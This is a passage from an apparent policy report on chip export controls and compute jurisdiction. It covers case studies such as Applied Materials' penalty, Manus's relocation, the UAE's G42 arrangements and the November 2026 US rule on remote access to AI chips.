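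The government said it expected ASML, in return, to keep investing in the Netherlands and to keep its legal and tax base there. The announcement mentions no binding promise by the company.

Eindhoven's mayor, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, warned in March 2025 that the expansion might fail despite the funding. Van Gerven (2025), in *Officials sound the alarm about stagnating Operation Beethoven*, says the obstacles are limits on nitrogen pollution, a congested electricity grid and a housing shortage, and adds that these obstacles made expansion elsewhere in Europe possible again.

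By September the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, was asking other companies to wait for electricity so that ASML could be connected first. DutchNews.nl's *European leaders are “personally courting” Dutch tech firms* (2025) also quotes Karremans as saying that other European heads of state were calling Dutch companies to lure them away.

ASML could credibly threaten to build its next plant elsewhere, but moving its existing operation would have meant replacing a skilled workforce and a network of nearby suppliers. Even a complete move would have left ASML dependent on German mirrors and on the light source developed in San Diego, so Germany and the United States would have kept their influence.

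The dispute was about growth. There is no sign that ASML used it to obtain looser export controls, but it could still affect them. EU governments issue their own export licences, so a plant in France would give the French government a say over machines shipped from there. The Dutch government has also now invested public money in ASML's growth, so it has another reason to resist controls that would reduce the company's sales.

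### Applied Materials in South Korea

Applied Materials, a Californian toolmaker, moved part of its production abroad to keep supplying SMIC. In February 2026 it agreed to pay $252.5 million for doing so.

The case concerned ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. Applied had built the main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to customers. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) states that in spring 2020 the company expected new restrictions on customers such as SMIC and began planning a "dual-build" process. Workers in Gloucester would partly build the modules, and a plant in South Korea that had refurbished old implanters would finish and test them.

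On 25 September 2020 BIS told Applied that it needed a licence to send many of its products to SMIC. The next day an Applied manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List that December, and Applied made its first dual-build shipment in March 2021. The company had set up the new assembly line in about six months, but had moved only the last stages of production there. It continued to supply every other implanter customer from Gloucester.

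Applied was also seeking licences during this time and feared that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors before BIS decided. The implanters brought in $112–150 million a year, and losing all of SMIC's business would have cost Applied more than $1 billion a year.

Applied's trade specialists made a legal error. They asked whether the work in South Korea had "substantially transformed" the equipment, a test customs officials use to decide which country an imported product comes from, for example when they set a tariff. The specialists gave particular weight to the hours of labour in South Korea and concluded that the implanters had become South Korean products and that the de minimis rule did not require a licence.

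The US export regulations cover all goods of American origin, wherever they are, and contain no substantial transformation test. Applied Materials began building each machine in Massachusetts after receiving an order from SMIC, and it sent nearly all the remaining parts to South Korea from the same plant. BIS concluded that further assembly and testing in South Korea did not make the machines foreign-made. The de minimis rule applies only to foreign-made products, so the company should not have gone on to apply it.

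Some facts made Applied's position look especially weak. One type of module sat in storage in South Korea, unaltered, until it went to China.

BIS counted 56 violations between November 2020 and July 2022, two of which were attempted shipments. The penalty was twice the value of the equipment, which was worth about $126 million. Applied Materials must also carry out two audits, and BIS can deny it export privileges for three years if it fails to pay the penalty or complete the audits. BIS (2026) announced that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer worked for the company.

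The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials, Rejects Customs’ Substantial Transformation Test* notes that BIS gave no clear standard for deciding when a tool is foreign-made, so other toolmakers cannot tell from the settlement how much they would have to move. In its order, BIS condemned a production process that began in the United States and got nearly all its parts there. A factory that bought most of its parts elsewhere would be a harder case.

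**Plants in Southeast Asia.** The same order describes production that did fall outside American rules. Each implanter needed an outer enclosure and a factory interface, which automates the implanter's operation. Applied had these made in Asia and shipped them to SMIC from Singapore. BIS accepted that they were foreign-made and that neither the de minimis rule nor the direct product rule covered them.

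American toolmakers' shipments to China from Malaysia and Singapore do not necessarily evade export controls, because the tools may be licensed, go to unrestricted buyers or fall outside the rules.

Foreign production offers less freedom than it did when Applied was supplying SMIC. Since December 2024, a single chip can be enough to bring a foreign-made tool under the direct product rules, and the American parent company remains subject to the rule on US persons. To avoid these rules, a toolmaker would have to replace its American technology and keep its American staff away from restricted work, as well as build the factory.

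### RISC-V in Switzerland

The RISC-V foundation had no factories to move. It maintains the RISC-V standard and coordinates the companies that develop it. RISC-V is an instruction set architecture, which specifies the basic commands that software can give a processor. Chip designers often license such architectures from Intel or Arm, but anyone can use RISC-V without paying.

The RISC-V Foundation, now RISC-V International, moved its legal seat from Delaware to Switzerland in March 2020, after the United States had restricted sales to Huawei. It said that members around the world wanted to be sure of continued access before investing in the technology. It also said that the United States had placed no export restrictions on RISC-V and that the move did not get round any. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, saw the decision as a warning. Prothom Alo's *US-based chip-tech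 group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears* reports him as saying that companies facing controls that were too tight would choose "to go overseas".

The move achieved its purpose. According to CSET, BIS cannot stop the Swiss organisation from publishing standards or prevent Chinese companies from taking part. Its only clear option is to restrict American participants, which would reduce American influence over the standard and probably would not stop its development. In 2019, the restrictions on Huawei drove American companies out of some telecommunications standards bodies, and BIS later made an exception so they could return.

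US Senator Warner (2025) complained to BIS that Chinese companies, some of them on the Entity List, held nearly half the seats on the foundation's board. He urged BIS to consider using its power over deemed exports, the sharing of controlled technology with foreigners, when American companies contribute to such projects. This would be difficult because, as Warner acknowledged, BIS has traditionally treated most open-source technology as outside its regulations.

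For the same reason, the foundation may not have needed to leave. The US government would probably have found its published standard hard to control even if the foundation had stayed in Delaware, and moving mainly protected it against a change in American policy. CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* reports that its membership grew from 236 in 2019 to over 4,600 in 2025, although a free standard might have attracted many of those members without the move.

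RISC-V's independence has had little effect on the supply of AI chips. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD typically use their own instruction sets for AI accelerators, so RISC-V helps a Chinese designer less with those chips than with ordinary processors. The designer still needs a foundry to make the chip, whichever instruction set it uses.

### Manus in Singapore

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with limited human help. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in Beijing in 2022 and launched the agent in March 2025. Two months later the American investor Benchmark Capital led a $75 million investment in the company.

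The investment drew scrutiny from the US government, which restricts American funding for Chinese AI companies. Anews' *Caught between great powers* (2026), an AFP report, cites a source who said an unexpected US investigation into Benchmark was the main reason for moving to Singapore. Butterfly Effect had planned to send only a small team but decided to relocate everything. In mid-2025 it dismissed dozens of employees in Beijing and Wuhan, moved its core staff and blocked Chinese users, but it remained registered in China.

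In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus for about $2 billion. Chinese officials began reviewing the deal and, in March 2026, reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* identifies them as Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao.

On 27 April China's National Development and Reform Commission, its main economic planning body, prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to withdraw it. The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block* reports that Beijing gave them several weeks to reverse the deal and restore Manus's Chinese assets to their original state.

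*The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that, under measures in force since 2021, China can review direct or indirect foreign investment that affects national security and order the parties to undo a prohibited transaction. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks the authorities looked at the substance of the business and gave little weight to its new address. The founders and much of the technology came from China. Transferring that technology to Meta may also have required permission under China's export controls.

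Beijing's public explanation was much shorter. According to *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China reviews investments in accordance with its laws. Zhou's account of the motives is therefore an informed interpretation.

Zhou describes the acquisition as proposed, but AFP reports that Manus's investors had already received their returns, which complicated the reversal. By June, Meta had reportedly cut Manus off from its internal systems. Early investors planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) adds that the company was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

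Manus announced on 1 September that it was operating independently again. In October its parent raised more than $500 million from investors including Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026) still describes Manus as based in Singapore, and reports that both founders appeared at a product launch there the previous month. The company was setting up teams to develop products for the Chinese market, which it had left in 2025.

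Moving to Singapore therefore did not free Manus's owners to sell it to an American company. Beijing could still put pressure on the parent company through its registration, and on the founders while they were in China. It would have less leverage over a start-up that incorporated abroad from the beginning and whose founders stayed out of China. Beijing might still claim authority over technology developed on Chinese territory, but it would have fewer ways to enforce an order.

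## Who has authority over a data centre: the host country or the operator's country?

A working data centre depends on its building, power supply and cables, so it cannot relocate as the AI company Manus did when it moved its core staff to Singapore within months. But the company running a data centre is often from another country, whose government can claim authority over the data centre alongside the host government.

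### What the host can do

A host government has the most influence before construction starts. A developer needs planning consent, a grid connection and usually environmental permits for water use and backup generators. A government that withholds one of these can stop the project without passing any law about AI. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state environmental permits for new very large ("hyperscale") data centres for up to a year.

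Richardson and colleagues studied data centres outside the United States and found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks at 12% of projects. The usual causes were political or regulatory trouble in the host country and shortages of money, energy, skilled staff or chips. The share of projects affected was 36% in Russia, 30% in Malaysia and 25% in the Netherlands, where environmental rules were the main obstacle.

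Once a data centre is running, the host country can tax it, inspect it and require it to report. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* says that Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their power use and their imports of graphics processors. A site that imports many chips but uses little power may have sent some of them elsewhere.

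The host can also cut the power or seize the equipment. When the United States agreed to sell chips to Gulf states, Just Security warned that a government in dispute with Washington might try to take control of them. But seizing the equipment would not necessarily enable a government to use it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, meaning jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which requires the ability to monitor the equipment and direct its work. Police who enter a server hall cannot read encrypted data, and they would struggle to run the site without the operator's staff and software.

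A host can also promise not to use its powers. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of its core government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. According to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has led discussion of similar "digital embassies" for Gulf states, though none exists yet.

### What the operator's home government can do

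The operator's home government gives its orders to the company. The best-known American law that works this way is the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act of 2018, which grew out of a drug-trafficking investigation. In 2013 a US judge issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails. Microsoft handed over account records stored in the United States but refused to hand over the emails, which were stored in Dublin. It did not deny that its American staff could retrieve them.

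A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the existing law did not reach emails Microsoft stored only on foreign servers. While the Supreme Court was considering the case, Congress changed the law to require providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is. Investigators obtained a new warrant for the same emails, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case because there was nothing left to decide.

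Under the CLOUD Act, investigators still generally need a warrant based on probable cause to read recent emails, but they can get basic subscriber details with a subpoena. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains that a provider can ask a court to cancel or change a demand that would make it break a foreign law. The Act grants this right only if the customer is a foreigner living outside the United States and the foreign country has a data-sharing agreement with Washington. Otherwise, the provider has to rely on comity, an older and vaguer doctrine of respect for foreign sovereignty.

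China's laws give it power both as the operator's country and as the host. CNA's *China's National Security Laws* reports that the National Intelligence Law requires Chinese citizens to assist in intelligence work. This gives Beijing a claim on the staff of Chinese operators abroad. As host, China also forbids anyone in the country to give data stored there to a foreign court or police force without official approval, under Article 36 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2021).

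An American company with a data centre in Shanghai could receive a US warrant that Chinese law forbids it to obey. China has no data-sharing agreement under the CLOUD Act, so the company could only ask an American court to defer to Chinese law under the doctrine of comity.

The Chinese system has fewer checks on the state. Cory (2026), in *Nigel Cory Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that no independent court in China can review the state's access to data, and that companies need not disclose that access. An American provider can challenge a demand for data in court, though a foreign customer has little protection.

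The CLOUD Act gives the US government access to data, but not the power to stop a customer from training an AI model or to take over the machines. The government would need other powers for that, such as sanctions, which can oblige American companies to stop serving a particular customer. Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments go further and use operators to keep records and enforce rules on AI. An operator knows who its customers are and how much computing power each one uses, and it can close an account remotely.

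### How often does a foreign company run the data centre?

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how far this kind of authority extends. They looked for projects in 193 countries during 2024, first by asking Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or national clouds. Where this produced nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases.

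The resulting list covered 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. The researchers recorded 26 facts about each project. They used a program to extract some of these from news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and checked the entries by hand. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided its cloud services, but not if it supplied only money or hardware.

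| Operator | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but almost half by value. By value, they were the only identified operators in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only ones in eight. Only five countries had operators from both: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia.

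The researchers then estimated how much of the world's computing power the United States could claim authority over. They took an industry estimate that 54% of capacity is on American soil and added 48% of the remaining 46%, for a total of 76%. Using the figure for AI investment raises the total to 80%.

These estimates are rough. More than half of the projects, with 36% of the investment, had no known operator, which is the largest gap in the data. The 76% figure counts all of these projects as outside American reach. If American companies had about 75% of this investment, the same share as where the operator is known, the total would be nearly 89%. Chinese projects are also missing from the data because little information about them is public. Including them would lower the total, since few are likely to have American operators.

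Investment is also an imperfect measure of computing power, because land, labour and imported equipment cost more in some countries than in others. Many projects had no published value. The 54% estimate comes from a survey of hyperscale data centres, most of which belong to American companies, so it may be too high for computing power in general. Asking about "sovereign" projects may have turned up more government-backed schemes than ordinary commercial ones.

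The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf agreements. Epoch AI's more recent estimate of who owns AI chips also suggests a wide American reach, but it counts owners instead of operators and includes sites in the United States.

### Does a local data centre bring sovereignty?

Many governments want data centres on their own soil so that they depend less on other countries. Building locally gives them a host's powers over the data centre, but the operator's home government keeps its authority over the operator. Richardson and colleagues also found American-designed processors in every AI project whose processors they could identify.

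heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* describes an analysis that legal scholars at the University of Cologne carried out for the German interior ministry. They concluded that American access to European data depends on who controls the data, regardless of where the server is. A German subsidiary must hand over data stored in Germany if its American parent has ultimate control. The same may apply to a wholly European company with significant business in the United States. Encryption does not reliably prevent access, because a provider could face penalties for locking itself out of data it should have kept for a court.

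Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which has its first site in the German state of Brandenburg, is meant to address such concerns. German companies led by EU residents run it, and Amazon says it can keep working if disconnected from the rest of Amazon's network. This would give Europe some protection if the US government ordered Amazon to cut off service. It offers less protection against a demand for data, since Amazon still owns the German companies. A court would have to decide whether the separation is strict enough to put the data outside Amazon's control.

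The opinion does not make American cloud services illegal in Europe. Heise also cites three lawyers who think companies can still use Microsoft's services and comply with data protection law, because the possibility that American authorities will demand data does not by itself make a provider unreliable. EU privacy regulators can prohibit a provider from transferring data to foreign authorities, but the provider then faces conflicting orders.

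In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) states that G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company, would build the campus and American companies would operate the data centres. The plan reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The United States would therefore have authority over the operators as well as the chips.

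The US government later allowed G42 to run some of the chips itself. In November 2025 it approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, urged the government to publish those requirements and noted that a one-gigawatt site needs about 500,000 chips.

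G42 had already made concessions. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that G42 removed Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. The deal gave Microsoft a board seat and the right to audit how G42 used its technology. By February 2026 G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system that would let American officials check who was using its clusters. G42 says the system will verify where the chips are and track how much work they do.

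The July 2026 rule that moved the UAE into the group of close partners also named the organisations there that can receive advanced chips without a licence. They are Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries. Everyone else in the country still needs a licence, including other state-owned companies. The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" by then or get new approval from BIS, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

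The rule does not define what becoming a US company involves. Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). G42 might have to register in an American state or sell a majority of its shares to American buyers, and it has reportedly held early talks about a sale. Either step would strengthen Washington's claim to authority over G42 on grounds of nationality, but a sale would also put American owners in control. Registration alone would leave the managers, staff and buildings in Abu Dhabi.

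The published terms and the general powers of the two governments suggest this division:

| Action | Emirati government | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the chips | Can cut the power or close the site | Can give orders to American operators; can only press G42, mainly by refusing new chips |
| Inspect them | Can enter the site | Can use G42's monitoring system; needs Emirati consent to enter |
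| Reassign them | Can seize them, in breach of the agreements | Can refuse a licence to transfer them to an unapproved company |

Critics think the United States has given up too much. The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump's Gulf AI Deals* argues that state-backed Emirati companies can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions the administration once promised, and that Washington will lose influence over powerful models in the UAE. The article overstates the number of companies, since the rule names only G42 and Core42. Its security objection is stronger, because the rule sets no conditions on how G42 protects its sites, and licence-free sales remove the chance to attach conditions to each shipment.

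However, Washington keeps considerable leverage through later sales. AI chips soon fall behind newer models, so if the UAE seized the chips it has, it would own ageing equipment and probably lose access to replacements. The expiry date gives G42 a more immediate reason to cooperate.

Saudi Arabia's Humain has a narrower permission than G42. June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, says the United States can revoke Humain's licence for a particular product or user. Saudi Arabia has also kept a Chinese option in Huawei, which has run a cloud service there since 2023.

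Under the agreement with Qatar announced in November 2026, up to 200,000 of the 300,000 chips will go to data centres in Qatar that American companies own, and the rest will go to a Qatari state company, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). The US government will have much more direct authority over the chips in the American-owned data centres.

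A data centre's location also exposes it to physical risks that no contract can remove. Iranian strikes hit two Amazon facilities in the UAE in March 2026, and Amazon said in September that it could not restore data held only in one of its zones there.

### Where the next data centre goes

An operator that dislikes a host's new rules can't move a finished data centre, but it can build the next one elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much electricity and land, and began to allow a limited number again in 2022. Developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, where land and power were cheaper and which was close enough to serve customers in Singapore without much delay. Johor had very little capacity before then but became one of Asia's main data-centre regions.

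Singapore's pause on new data centres was only one reason these projects went to Johor, since demand for AI would have brought some of them there anyway. Malaysia gained authority over much of the growth, while Singapore kept authority over its existing data centres. Malaysia's planned disclosure rules will be harder to avoid than a pause on new building, because they apply to sites where companies have already invested.

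Companies can do something similar within the United States. xAI built its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, near the Mississippi border. Its gas turbines at an earlier Memphis site had met local opposition and needed a county permit. In 2025 the company bought a former power-station site across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and installed turbines there to supply Colossus 2. Mississippi's regulator let xAI run them temporarily without the usual air permit. This put the most contested part of the project under a different state's rules from the chips.

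**American moratoria in 2026.** Opposition to data centres grew quickly in 2026, mainly over electricity bills, water and noise. Lawmakers in at least 11 states had proposed temporary bans by March (KBIA, *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials*, 2026). By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026). State politicians also became less eager to attract the industry. Bernard's *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026) found that 11% of data-centre bills in the 2026 sessions offered new or larger incentives, down from 32% in an earlier set.

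In April, Maine's legislature became the first to pass a statewide freeze. The bill covered data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but it had not taken effect by July, when New York became the first state with a moratorium in force. New York's legislature had passed a broader bill in June that would have paused permits for data centres above 20 megawatts for one year and set permanent rules on energy use and electricity charges. According to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*, Governor Hochul issued a narrower executive order instead of signing it. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that a bill with stringent rules was on its way to her desk in early December.

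Local governments are in a weaker position because their powers come from the state. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a proposed ban after a state senator wrote that they had no authority to impose one and threatened legal action. Developers have sued over moratoria elsewhere, and several local governments have withdrawn or replaced theirs.

There is little evidence so far that projects have moved as a result. A site-selection consultant quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Maine Set to Become First State to Halt New AI Data Centers* (2026) said that proposed local restrictions "do limit where we are looking". A developer in Jay, Maine, complained that the state's bill covered his project, but did not say he would move it elsewhere. Most of the pauses are also too recent and too short to show much effect on projects that take years to plan.

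Developers have plenty of other places to go. Getlen (2026), in *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*, gives figures for large data centres in three states:

| State | Operating | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 205 MW | 9,797 MW |
| Virginia | 17,378 MW | 36,406 MW |
| Texas | 7,036 MW | 98,633 MW |

New York's planned projects equal only about 7% of what developers plan in the other two states, so a pause in New York alone would hardly slow the country's growth, even if the state lost every project. These totals are probably too high, because many planned projects never get built. A national pause could slow growth, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in March 2026 to stop new construction until Congress passes laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI.

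### At sea and in orbit

A data centre outside every country's territory would have no host country, but it would still have a home government. Under the law of the sea, a ship on the high seas is normally subject only to the state whose flag it flies. A coastal state has full authority in its territorial waters, up to 12 nautical miles from shore. It also has jurisdiction over artificial islands and commercial installations in its exclusive economic zone, which can extend to 200 nautical miles. Some government would probably still have leverage over a floating data centre that needs a cable to the coast for power or data.

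The main rule for data centres in orbit is Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, under which the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Only a launching state can register an object, and launching states include those that arrange the launch or provide the launch site. The treaty also makes governments responsible for authorising and supervising their companies' activities in space. A data centre that an American company launched from Florida would therefore remain under American authority. It would not need approval from a local planning office, and a host government could not cut off its electricity.

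## Can governments control computing power rented from abroad?

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced AI chip may still be able to rent one in another country. For example, it can send its data and programs over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia and get the results back. Lawyers call this remote access. The chip stays where its supplier lawfully delivered it, so a rule that covers only shipments does not apply.

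### Why export rules did not cover renting

Export controls traditionally cover goods, software and technical knowledge. A cloud customer who only uses a distant machine receives none of these. For this reason, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations. It repeated the advice in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

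The October 2023 rule applied to advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. It was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting these chips through foreign subsidiaries, but it was unclear whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company that only rented it from a Malaysian owner. According to National Law Review, many companies took renting to be legal, and data centres in neighbouring countries grew to meet Chinese demand.

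### How much do Chinese companies rent?

The reported cases give little idea of how much computing power Chinese companies rent in total. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties after the first controls. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* (2025) reports second-hand that engineers from an unnamed Chinese company took 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia, where they used data centres with American chips to develop AI models. The company planned to bring the models back to China.

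Trade figures suggest that renting computing power from abroad became common. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips in the mid-2020s. But those chips also served local and American customers, and smugglers may have taken some of them to China.

*'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports a rough estimate from a single anonymous source, a former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project. He said that operators might have reserved for Chinese clients half of the electricity they had contracted for future AI demand. The estimate concerns planned capacity, not chips already running.

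The Malaysian government does not have a better figure. Its trade ministry had no details of operators' Chinese customers in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Operators had never had to disclose these details, and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Colocation companies may not know who uses the chips, because they provide only space, power and cooling for other companies' servers.

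Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, but they can also rent it from abroad, so the share they can use is larger by an unknown amount.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore, was a large Nvidia customer. US authorities began investigating it in 2024 over concerns that it had helped Chinese buyers get restricted technology. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, Commerce Department officials asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list a month later. On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List.

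BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the listing does not state that any diversion occurred. The US Justice and Commerce departments have spoken only of criminal conduct that "may have occurred", and Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. Malaysia is investigating the local subsidiary, but its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November that he had not seen documents showing that data-centre tenants had traded chips.

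The suspicions could involve sending restricted chips to China without a licence, which was clearly illegal, or letting Chinese customers use chips in Southeast Asia, which many companies believed they could lawfully do until November 2026. Sales records alone would not distinguish the two, because Nvidia's customer would be a Singaporean company in both cases.

Megaspeed's ownership is also hard to classify. Outlook India's *US Blacklists Singapore-Based Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Espionage Probe And Alice Huang Ties* identifies the controlling shareholder as Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman who founded the company. US officials suspect Huang of links to Chinese intelligence, an allegation China calls groundless. Megaspeed says Huang left in August 2025, but leaving management would not by itself end her control as a shareholder.

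A seller that looked only at the address of Megaspeed's headquarters would have classed it as Singaporean. Even governments disagree about the nationality of the group's companies. BIS listed three of them under Malaysia, but the Malaysian government says only two are Malaysian. The other may be PT Megaspeed International, since "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company.

Chris McGuire, a former White House export-control official, argued that the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's processors. BIS had left out the footnote that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate direct product rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. That seems right for the most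 powerful chips, but the missing footnote could still matter for weaker ones.

### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report foreigners who used their services to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal had not taken effect when the Biden administration left office a year later. It covered American cloud companies and their foreign resellers, so it would not have applied to a Malaysian company renting out its own Nvidia chips.

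The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, instead limited how many of the most advanced chips most countries could get. It required licences for these chips worldwide, with easier terms for 18 close partners. Approved data-centre companies could receive more chips if they met security conditions and followed limits on where they put their computing power. The rule would also have controlled exports of some models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It would have restricted Chinese companies' access to rented computing power indirectly, by limiting how many chips were available to rent in countries such as Malaysia.

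Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) gives the official reasons: the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged diplomatic relations. Chip companies and several US partners had protested against it.

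On the same day, BIS also warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trained models for Chinese companies was a "red flag", because the models might have military-intelligence uses or help to develop weapons of mass destruction. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) adds that a foreign company could end up on the Entity List for training such a model. The warning gave sellers a reason to ask questions, but it did not ban ordinary commercial renting.

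On 12 January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled technology through the internet or cloud services (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). The bill had not become law by November, when BIS issued a rule without it.

### The rule of November 2026

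The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre in any foreign country if the sender knows that the site gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide applications case by case.

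Under the rule, a company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary counts. The rule also covers indirect access. If a Thai company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the computing power counts towards the limit.

**Linked data centres.** BIS treats sites that share work over a network as a single system and adds up their computing power. An operator therefore cannot stay below the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work between two connected buildings.

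If a Malaysian operator imports chips for a local bank and later rents them to a Chinese AI company, BIS treats the change as an "in-country transfer", which needs a licence even though the chips stay where they are. This is how the rule applies an export law to renting. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the requirement applies even to operators that had no part in importing the chips, and that American operators are not exempt.

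Anyone selling chips to a foreign data centre must find out how it screens its customers, including whether people or companies in China own or control them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use. A seller such as Nvidia would then risk a violation if it completed the sale without resolving the doubt.

The licence requirement does not cover computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese shopping company can therefore rent any number of chips to choose which products its customers see. The exemption excludes systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS considers recommender systems less dangerous, but the same chips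 can run both kinds of system, so an inspector would have to examine the software to know which kind a customer was running.

**Existing services.** Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule does not define "significant" here, though lawyers expect it to mean the same limit. WilmerHale points out that the rule also does not identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift.

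Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a US export licence, regardless of who will use them. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a monthly report. Microsoft can therefore bring chips to Johor without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The National Law Review notes that BIS will consider how effective a country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. This gives the five governments a reason to police their data centres.

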